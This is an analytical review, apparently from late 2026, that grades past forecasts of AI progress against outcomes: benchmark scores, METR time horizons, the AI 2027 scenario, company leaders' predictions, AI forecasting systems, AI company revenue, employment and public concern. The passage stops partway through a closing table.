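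Steinhardt had guessed in 2022 that researchers would do worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but he changed his mind when he saw the XPT forecasts. He thought researchers who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't. The researchers he had in mind in 2022 had only chatted about AI progress in hallways, while the XPT's experts wrote down numbers and had some incentive to get them right. These differences may also explain part of the gap between the XPT's experts and the hundreds of researchers who answered the 2022 survey a few months earlier.

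The hydrogen and carbon capture questions are a further reason for doubt. Both technologies had short records, so the experts who predicted fast progress there can't have been extending a long, steady trend. They may have believed companies' plans or expected new government support to work quickly. The AI experts could likewise have based their higher forecasts on confidence in their field rather than on a measured growth rate.

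Steinhardt's own forecasts are more informative about method, because he published his reasoning in advance. For MATH, he looked at the overall rate of progress, then listed ways developers could improve on Minerva and estimated how many points each would add. The list included larger models and better ways of getting a model to work through a problem in steps. He thought that some of these improvements would happen within the year, and most of them did. However, he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data, and he didn't consider that the next model to set a record might have had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva, which it did. Some of these errors offset one another, so his accuracy on MATH was partly luck. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models, but slightly underestimated how much they would help.

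His method combined a trend with an inside view of how developers would continue it. With only two benchmarks and one year, as he acknowledges, the results can't show that this combination works better than either part alone.

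## Forecasts of AI capabilities made since late 2024

By the end of 2024, forecasters knew that most people had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and they had more results to extrapolate from. Their forecasts for 2025 were much closer, some too high and others too low. Their forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low again, but it's hard to tell by how much because some of the tests have become too easy to measure what AI systems can do.

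### Benchmark scores in 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, launched a survey in which people forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a typical sample of experts or generalists. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

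| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improving machine learning code on seven open-ended tasks | 0.6 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
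| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024, while people were still answering.)

The median forecast was closer to the result than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, even with o3's scores as the starting point. On FrontierMath it was almost exact, but partly by luck, because the median of forecasts made before o3's announcement was about 30% below the result and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's tests, while the result came from Epoch AI's, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

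The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that some had only remarked on how hard the tasks were, without extrapolating from the benchmark's past scores. Others forecast low scores partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones, since an AI system that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Forecasters and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Some of the survey's respondents had argued that scores usually approach the ceiling soon after they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

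The forecasters may have been nearly right about AI's abilities but overestimated the highest score realistically achievable on the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the result, since other analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10% of them. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them, and reported that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84%. A system that saw the accepted answers in training could score higher, because it can pass faulty tests.

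Fewer than 40% of respondents also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the result. The result fell within those ranges 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. Forecasters did much worse in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, where two of the four first-year results fell outside their 90% ranges.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for the following year's benchmark scores than those who expected this later, but they were no more accurate. Their forecasts had an average accuracy score of −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

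Cotra came third overall in the survey, although she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. About a week after she registered her forecasts, o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to 24%, as she explains on Planned Obsolescence. Nobody could have predicted that jump by extrapolating from past scores, because the benchmark was less than two months old.

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its systems' abilities were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose too, but respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Many had argued that AI systems would struggle to invent new threats. But a system could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving useful help to people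 with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met it that way.

### Mathematics and programming

LEAP's forecasts of mathematics scores were much too low. In 2025 only 23% of its experts predicted that AI systems would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel that August, made higher forecasts than most, predicting a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

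The AI Digest's result of 40.7% confirms the first of those figures. The second may not be fully comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the rise could come from those corrections. But they don't explain why the forecasts were too low, since the score had passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 before 2026 began.

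Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the Forecasting Research Institute treats as the minimum result for 2026. The panel's forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

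Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%), and solving only three more would give 53%, so Todd was probably using a different system or a different quarter's problems. The 33% figure is better documented and is more than twice the experts' forecast.

With only 15 problems, luck matters. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such systems would do so is higher. The same reader noted that the four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, and between them had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added only two problems to that total.

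The largest error may have been about research mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem, according to Todd. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters a related question, and the experts thought it 60% likely that AI would at least substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

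In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its systems had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to validate the proof, so the forecasts can't be scored yet. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. LEAP's sceptical mathematician relied on the same gap when contrasting Olympiad problems with the Millennium Prize Problems. The gap looks much narrower now, even if this proof turns out to be wrong, because OpenAI has since claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

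### Time horizons

METR also estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five, which is much shorter than the usual 50% time horizon. In LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists started from a best value of 1.5 hours and predicted what it would be by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

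These medians almost exactly match the long-run trend. If 1.5 hours doubled every seven months, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace since 2024, would give 6.4 hours, near Todd's forecast of 6 hours.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast for December and came close to the other two forecasts. Todd dates the three-hour horizon to April, probably using the date Anthropic announced the model rather than the date of METR's measurement. A footnote from the AI Futures Project gives the announcement date as 7 April.

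The three-hour system existed before the survey began, so panelists saw a starting value that was already out of date. Similarly, some XPT participants forecast MATH scores without knowing about Minerva. An up-to-date starting value would probably have raised the panelists' forecasts, even with the same method.

The panel's longer-range forecasts imply that growth will slow sharply. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 to 8 hours by about September 2027. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. So the typical expert expected growth to roughly follow the long-run trend until December and then be much slower.

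Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40 hours. By early March she expected more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured. She looked at results on individual tasks rather than taking METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts and four of them every time.

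METR had timed people on only five of those 19 tasks and estimated the rest. It put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true value in December is 30 hours, METR may be unable to distinguish it from 100. The data then couldn't show that Cotra's original forecast was more accurate than her revised one.

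Her forecast for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is easier to check. In January the best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she extended the trend and predicted 169 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September, so her forecast is likely to be close or slightly too low. She also calculated that an index of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the index. That was too low, because FrontierMath scores passed 85% while the index was still below 169.

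She also listed five things that AI systems probably would be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that they probably wouldn't, and expected to be wrong about one in each list. The first list included solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which the systems with perfect scores did in July. The second list included writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That prediction looks likely to be wrong if even a few of OpenAI's claimed results hold up.

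### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027* is one of the few forecasts of fast AI progress with enough dated numbers to grade. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its predictions with real progress and concluded in February 2026 that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025.

That figure depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75 to 84%. The second method gives more weight to computing power, which was mostly on schedule and was the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. The authors prefer the first method because they are less uncertain about the supply of computing power than about what AI systems will be able to do with it.

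In August they raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from the choice of measures, because they had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The SWE-bench Verified score had risen by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, about a fifth of the predicted pace, so leaving it out would raise the average. They also dropped predictions about computing power from late 2025, which might have lowered it.

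The scenario's forecast for time horizons is harder to grade because its original chart contained an error. Progress in 2025 was 66% as fast as the line in that chart, but 104% as fast as a typical run of the model behind it. In that typical run, the 80% time horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. To get there from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in the nine months from April, the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks.

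The scenario describes what its authors considered the most likely single course of events, but their median dates were later, so even a pace of 65% doesn't mean they were too optimistic overall. For example, Lifland's median date for an AI system that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario puts it in March 2027. Progress at 65 to 90% of the scenario's pace could therefore be faster than he expected.

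Company leaders have made bolder claims. In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, concludes that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, although the answer depends partly on what counts. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, so by its own count the company was still short of 90% eight months after the latest date Amodei gave for that prediction.

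Greenblatt also thinks the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude made them only 20 to 40% faster when it was probably writing most of their code. A prediction about lines of code can therefore come true without the productivity gain listeners might expect.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that he expected AI systems to move from tasks of several hours to tasks of several days in 2026. METR estimates Mythos Preview's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be at least 16 hours, or two working days, which fits his forecast. At an 80% success rate, the estimate is about three hours, which so far falls short of it.

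Anthropic made the boldest dated claim, which is still unresolved. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which it often describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt takes this to include AI that can do all or almost all AI research, and would count the prediction as wrong if AI systems clearly couldn't do that by July 2027. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true and estimated that time horizons would have to double in less than a month for that to happen. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all AI research by the end of 2026.

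Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that people would have done well to expect their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months. That fits Amodei's claims about code fairly well. But the rule allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as forecast, which matters far more for a claim about 2030 than for one about the next few months.

### AI systems as forecasters

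The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. After Silver's prediction, the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from published data, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

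At that point the superforecasters' Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.081. The best AI model's was 0.101, and the best AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute extended this trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

LEAP's panelists gave later dates than the straight-line extrapolation. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters who gave early dates also argued that the benchmark's design favours AI, so they may not have seen beating the score as significant.

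In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a shortfall at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with the AI systems being slightly less accurate.

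By September, the best specialised AI system had almost caught up with superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's accuracy index, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61. Cassi's system searches for recent information, breaks questions into parts and combines the forecasts of several models. The straight-line extrapolation from October was about four months too late for the best specialised systems, but general-purpose models used on their own were still well behind superforecasters.

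#### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised several objections in February. The superforecasters answered questions for the benchmark only once, in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgment. And because the institute tests many systems every two weeks, one could eventually outscore the superforecasters by luck.

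Some of these objections have weakened. In February, the best AI system's error on the prediction-market questions was almost 50% larger than the superforecasters'. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too. Luck could explain one system matching the superforecasters, but it is less likely to explain several systems from different companies doing so. The old baseline remains a serious problem. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

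ForecastBench questions take anywhere from a week to ten years to resolve, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The results so far come mostly from the short-range questions. AI systems have matched superforecasters on these, the kind on which superforecasters earned their reputation, but have not been shown to match them on long-range questions.

Metaculus, which has people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, has found a larger human advantage. A team of its best forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and by a wider margin in the last two than in the first two. In May 2026 its best forecasters were still ahead of individual bots. A linear extrapolation of simple bots' scores showed them catching up around June 2027.

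In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used the same trend, added an estimated nine months' advantage for bots with better research tools, and got a date about six months away. By November, the blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claimed that AI now equals or beats top humans on both ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament. It added that AI systems are probably still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

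If the July result holds up, Silver was wrong by about a decade and Cowen was right. LEAP's median dates also look too late, though they were for AI beating the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them. Todd writes that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, but this isn't true of every question. LEAP's superforecasters gave earlier median dates than its experts for both ForecastBench and the 8-hour time horizon.

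### Which rule would have won?

For two general measures of AI progress, we can compare the results with what simple rules would have predicted in late 2025. In the comparison below, the older trend is time horizons doubling every seven months and Epoch AI's index rising 8 points a year. The recent trend is time horizons doubling every four months and the index rising 15 points a year.

| Measure | No change | Older trend | Recent trend | Result |
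|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, November 2025 to April 2026 | 5.3 hours | 8.2 hours | 11.4 hours | At least 16 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, December 2025 to September 2026 | 155 | 161 | 166 | 167 |

Extrapolating the recent trend gave the most accurate forecast both times, and assuming no change gave the least accurate. The same was true for predictions of AI forecasting skill, where a straight-line extrapolation was more accurate than every group on the LEAP panel.

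For time horizons, a rule that assumed faster growth would have been even more accurate. Reaching 16 hours by April required a doubling about every 12 weeks. But both dates in that row are those of record-breaking systems, and growth looks faster when the period ends on the day of a new record than when it ends a month earlier. The AI Futures Project also considers Mythos Preview above the long-term trend for Anthropic's systems. Epoch AI's broader index rose only slightly faster than the recent trend, so it gives little support to a forecast of rapid acceleration.

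Extrapolations of FrontierMath scores can depend heavily on the starting point. From o3's 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later, the odds of solving a problem roughly doubled. Continuing at that rate would have given about 54% by September 2026. A forecaster who started from the 2% score of a few weeks before o3's result would have seen the odds rise about 34-fold and predicted about 89%. The reported result was 94%, so the forecast that included the jump from 2% to 24% was closer, although a cautious forecaster might have dismissed that jump as a one-off.

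The forecasting rule that worked best in 2026 didn't work best in every case in 2025. People who expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep rising steeply were too optimistic, and so was Cotra on most of the survey's benchmarks. The successes of 2026 also aren't independent of one another, because the same new models set records in mathematics, programming and time horizons.

Saturated tests make it hard to tell whether progress is following the recent trend or is faster. A score of 94% has almost no room to rise, so it is hard to test a higher forecast. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't fully comparable. For time horizons, the recent trend implies about 50 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra's revised forecast is over 100 hours. To distinguish between them, METR would need many new tasks that take people a week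 or more, and it would have to pay people to do them.

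## Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory

A forecaster can get next year's benchmark scores right and still be wrong about how much money AI companies will earn or how many jobs AI will replace. Generalists often expect these effects to be delayed, because customers have to find a use for a new system, fit it into their work and sometimes wait for a regulator. Forecasts that assumed such a delay were too low for revenue, which has grown much faster than almost anyone predicted, but were more accurate for employment, economic output and public concern about AI, which have changed little so far.

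### Revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue scales recent revenue up to a full year, so a company that earns $1 billion in December has annualised revenue of $12 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. Respondents were also too confident. They gave ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the result, but only 58% of those ranges did, a lower share than on any of the survey's benchmarks.

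Part of the error came from an outdated starting value. The survey listed the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling gives $14.1 billion from the old total and $19.2 billion from the newer one, so the outdated baseline accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

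Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. Anyone who just multiplied the survey's figure would also have avoided the problem.

Extrapolating OpenAI and Anthropic's 2024 revenue growth would have given a better forecast for 2025 than assuming no change, but the forecast would still have been too low. In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), You and Bye estimate that their combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024. The same growth in 2025 would have raised it from $6.4 billion to about $20 billion. That forecast would have been 35% too low, while a no-change forecast would have been 79% too low.

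#### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for the end of 2026 varied widely, even among people who expected fast growth.

| Forecaster or rule | Annualised revenue at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change from the end of 2025 | $30 billion |
| LEAP's superforecasters | $90 billion |
| Cotra | $110 billion |
| Another year of 2025's growth (4.7-fold) | $141 billion |
| Todd | $225 billion |

(The superforecasters' figure covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Cotra's also includes xAI, and Todd describes his as revenue for frontier AI in general.)

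The latest reported run rates add up to $131 billion. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), and OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The superforecasters did not assume the status quo, since they predicted that revenue would triple in a year, but the two companies still passed the predicted figure by August. A forecast that simply repeated the growth of 2025 looks likely to be one of the closest.

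The companies also seem to have expected slower growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold growth or less. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), Anthropic's total revenue rose from $4.59 billion in 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a sevenfold increase with a quarter of the year left. Anthropic's staff presumably knew more about its customers and coming products than any superforecaster did, so a lack of inside information can't fully explain why outsiders' forecasts were too low.

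Revenue exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*, which was about $38 billion a year for the leading AI company in September 2026. Anthropic's run rate at the end of that month was $71 billion, 87% higher. The scenario's authors nevertheless think AI progress as a whole has been slower than they described.

#### How reliable are the revenue figures?

All the run rates are unaudited. Anthropic published its own in the filing for its stock market listing, but a run rate is a company's own calculation, not a standard accounting measure. The $4.59 billion for 2025 is the most reliable number here because US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing. Quarterly accounts are normally unaudited, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, roughly agrees with its run rate.

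OpenAI's figures are less reliable because they come from unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the $50 billion for November, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, but Reuters later reported $50 billion for the same month. OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives, so Anthropic's revenue looks larger in comparison.

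Even allowing for these problems, the low forecasts were probably too low. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, again from an unnamed source. Four times the two companies' combined revenue for that quarter is $108 billion, still well above $90 billion.

#### Has the growth started to fade?

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI's combined growth in 2025. OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in October and November, which the people who gave the figure largely blamed on the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

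In August, You and Bye had suggested that the burst might be temporary. They thought coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, had become good enough in late 2025 for many more customers to pay for them. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and then only threefold in 2024. If revenue jumps whenever AI systems become good enough for a new kind of work, future growth depends on how many jumps remain and how soon they come.

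Todd's forecast of $225 billion now looks too high. It equals what a full year of growth would have given at the pace of the first eight months of 2026, when revenue was growing 7.5-fold a year. In this case, letting the recent growth rate fade towards the older one would have worked better than extending it.

### Jobs and economic output

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't had one. This is only a small success for status-quo forecasting, because most people who expected fast AI progress made the same forecast.

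*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium term. Five years of growth at 2.5% rather than 2.0% would leave the economy about 2.5% larger, a difference that an ordinary recession could hide.

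Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly and outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that experts still forecast economic growth of only around 4% a year in this scenario. They expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that economists expected a mostly modest early change in this scenario, with the share at 59.3% in 2030.

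Superforecasters tended to predict slower AI progress than the AI experts did, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a summary of the study for investors. But all the groups expected moderate progress to add only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, so generalists aren't the only people who expect friction. The AI experts were more optimistic about rapid progress, which the summary attributes partly to people promoting their own field. The experts may also know better what the systems can do, and it's impossible to tell from the forecasts which explanation is right.

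Participants in a public tournament on Metaculus were gloomier about jobs. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026), which helped launch the project, reports that they expected total US employment to fall by 1.9% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2035. The government projects that employment will rise by 3.1% over the decade. This difference will take years to appear clearly in the data. The tournament forecasts were also preliminary, published two weeks after it opened.

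#### Young workers

If AI is already reducing employment, recent graduates may be among the first affected, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Unemployment among graduates has risen, but economists disagree about the cause. Many blame high interest rates and suspect that some companies cite AI to cover up bad management when they lay people off, according to the *New York Times*, cited by Chivers (2026) in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*.

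High interest rates should reduce hiring across much of the economy, whereas AI should mainly reduce it in jobs such as programming, where AI systems can do much of a beginner's work. But technology companies may also be unusually sensitive to interest rates, since many hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. A fall in junior programming jobs is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Comparing young and experienced workers in the same companies would help separate the two effects, although companies often cut junior hiring first in any downturn.

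The Metaculus participants expected unemployment among new graduates to more than double, to 12%, by 2035. That increase might barely change the national rate. If new graduates were 1% of the workforce and their unemployment rate rose from 6% to 12%, total unemployment would rise by 0.06 percentage points. A forecast of no change in total unemployment could therefore be right even if graduates had great difficulty finding work.

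#### How much people use AI

Forecasts of how much people would use AI at work have been too low, but by less than the revenue forecasts. Todd reports that most LEAP panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. His own forecast of 12% by 2027 is still possible.

Businesses are also spending much more on AI. Anthropic had 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The increase exaggerates the spread of AI because it includes companies that already used Claude a little and now use it a lot, and some that switched from a competitor.

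Low overall use of AI helps explain why rapid growth in AI revenue has hardly changed economic output. If AI assisted with 5.7% of work and made each of those tasks 20% faster, it would save only about 1.1% of working time, and workers would spend some of that checking the results or taking longer breaks.

### Public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey overestimated how worried the public would become. They forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. In late 2024 about 0.4% did. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

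A no-change forecast would have been much closer, though slightly too low because concern did rise. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is only six people, so two or three unusual answers could account for the whole increase.

Some respondents predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract attention. They may have been right that people would worry more about AI, but the question allowed only one most important problem, and someone very worried about AI can still name the cost of living. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a round number that sounded small. It compares the overestimate to economists' common complaint that technologists exaggerate the importance of their technology.

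Expectations about AI's eventual importance have risen, especially among superforecasters. LEAP has twice asked its panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which roughly halved the gap between the groups in nine months. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

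But many people apparently expect that to take longer than a few years. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group the institute surveyed thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

### Why capabilities and their effects can diverge

Forecasters have less data to extrapolate from when they predict AI's effects outside the laboratory. Developers publish scores for the same benchmark several times a year, while official statistics on jobs and output arrive late and mostly measure things other than AI. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why respondents to the AI Digest's survey did worse at forecasting real-world outcomes. Measures can also disappear. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so nobody could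 score the forecasts.

Forecasts of AI's effects can start from an outdated view of the technology. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters thought AI was years away from a biology test result that models had already achieved. Some XPT participants similarly underestimated existing AI when they hadn't heard about Minerva. However, the biosecurity forecasters' mistake was about test performance, which doesn't measure how many people will try to misuse a model.

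Adoption adds its own delay. A developer can test a new model on a benchmark the day it is ready, but a bank or a hospital has to buy the model, connect it to its records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Better models can shorten some of these steps but can't remove them all. Coding agents probably spread quickly because programmers could install them and check the results themselves. You and Bye point out that revenue would keep growing for a while even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing systems.

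Regulation can completely block AI's effects outside the laboratory. An AI system might design an excellent drug this year, but the drug would still need clinical trials before anyone could sell it. Driverless cars have to satisfy regulators in each new place, which is one reason to doubt forecasts based only on how well the cars drive. Trends that depend on such rules are hard to extrapolate, because a government can suddenly change a rule it has kept for decades.

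#### A small share that grows quickly

Even without these obstacles, AI could grow very fast for years before it had much effect on economic statistics. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at around a thousandth of the world economy. They calculate that revenue tripling every year would match the current world economy in about six years, so before then either growth must slow or AI must dramatically change the economy.

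The table uses a simplified version of their numbers. AI starts at 0.1% of an economy in which everything else grows by 2% a year. In one case, AI revenue triples every year. In the other, it triples for two years, then doubles, then grows by 50% and finally by 25%.

| Year | AI's share if it keeps tripling | Growth of the whole economy if AI keeps tripling | Growth of the whole economy if AI slows down |
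|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
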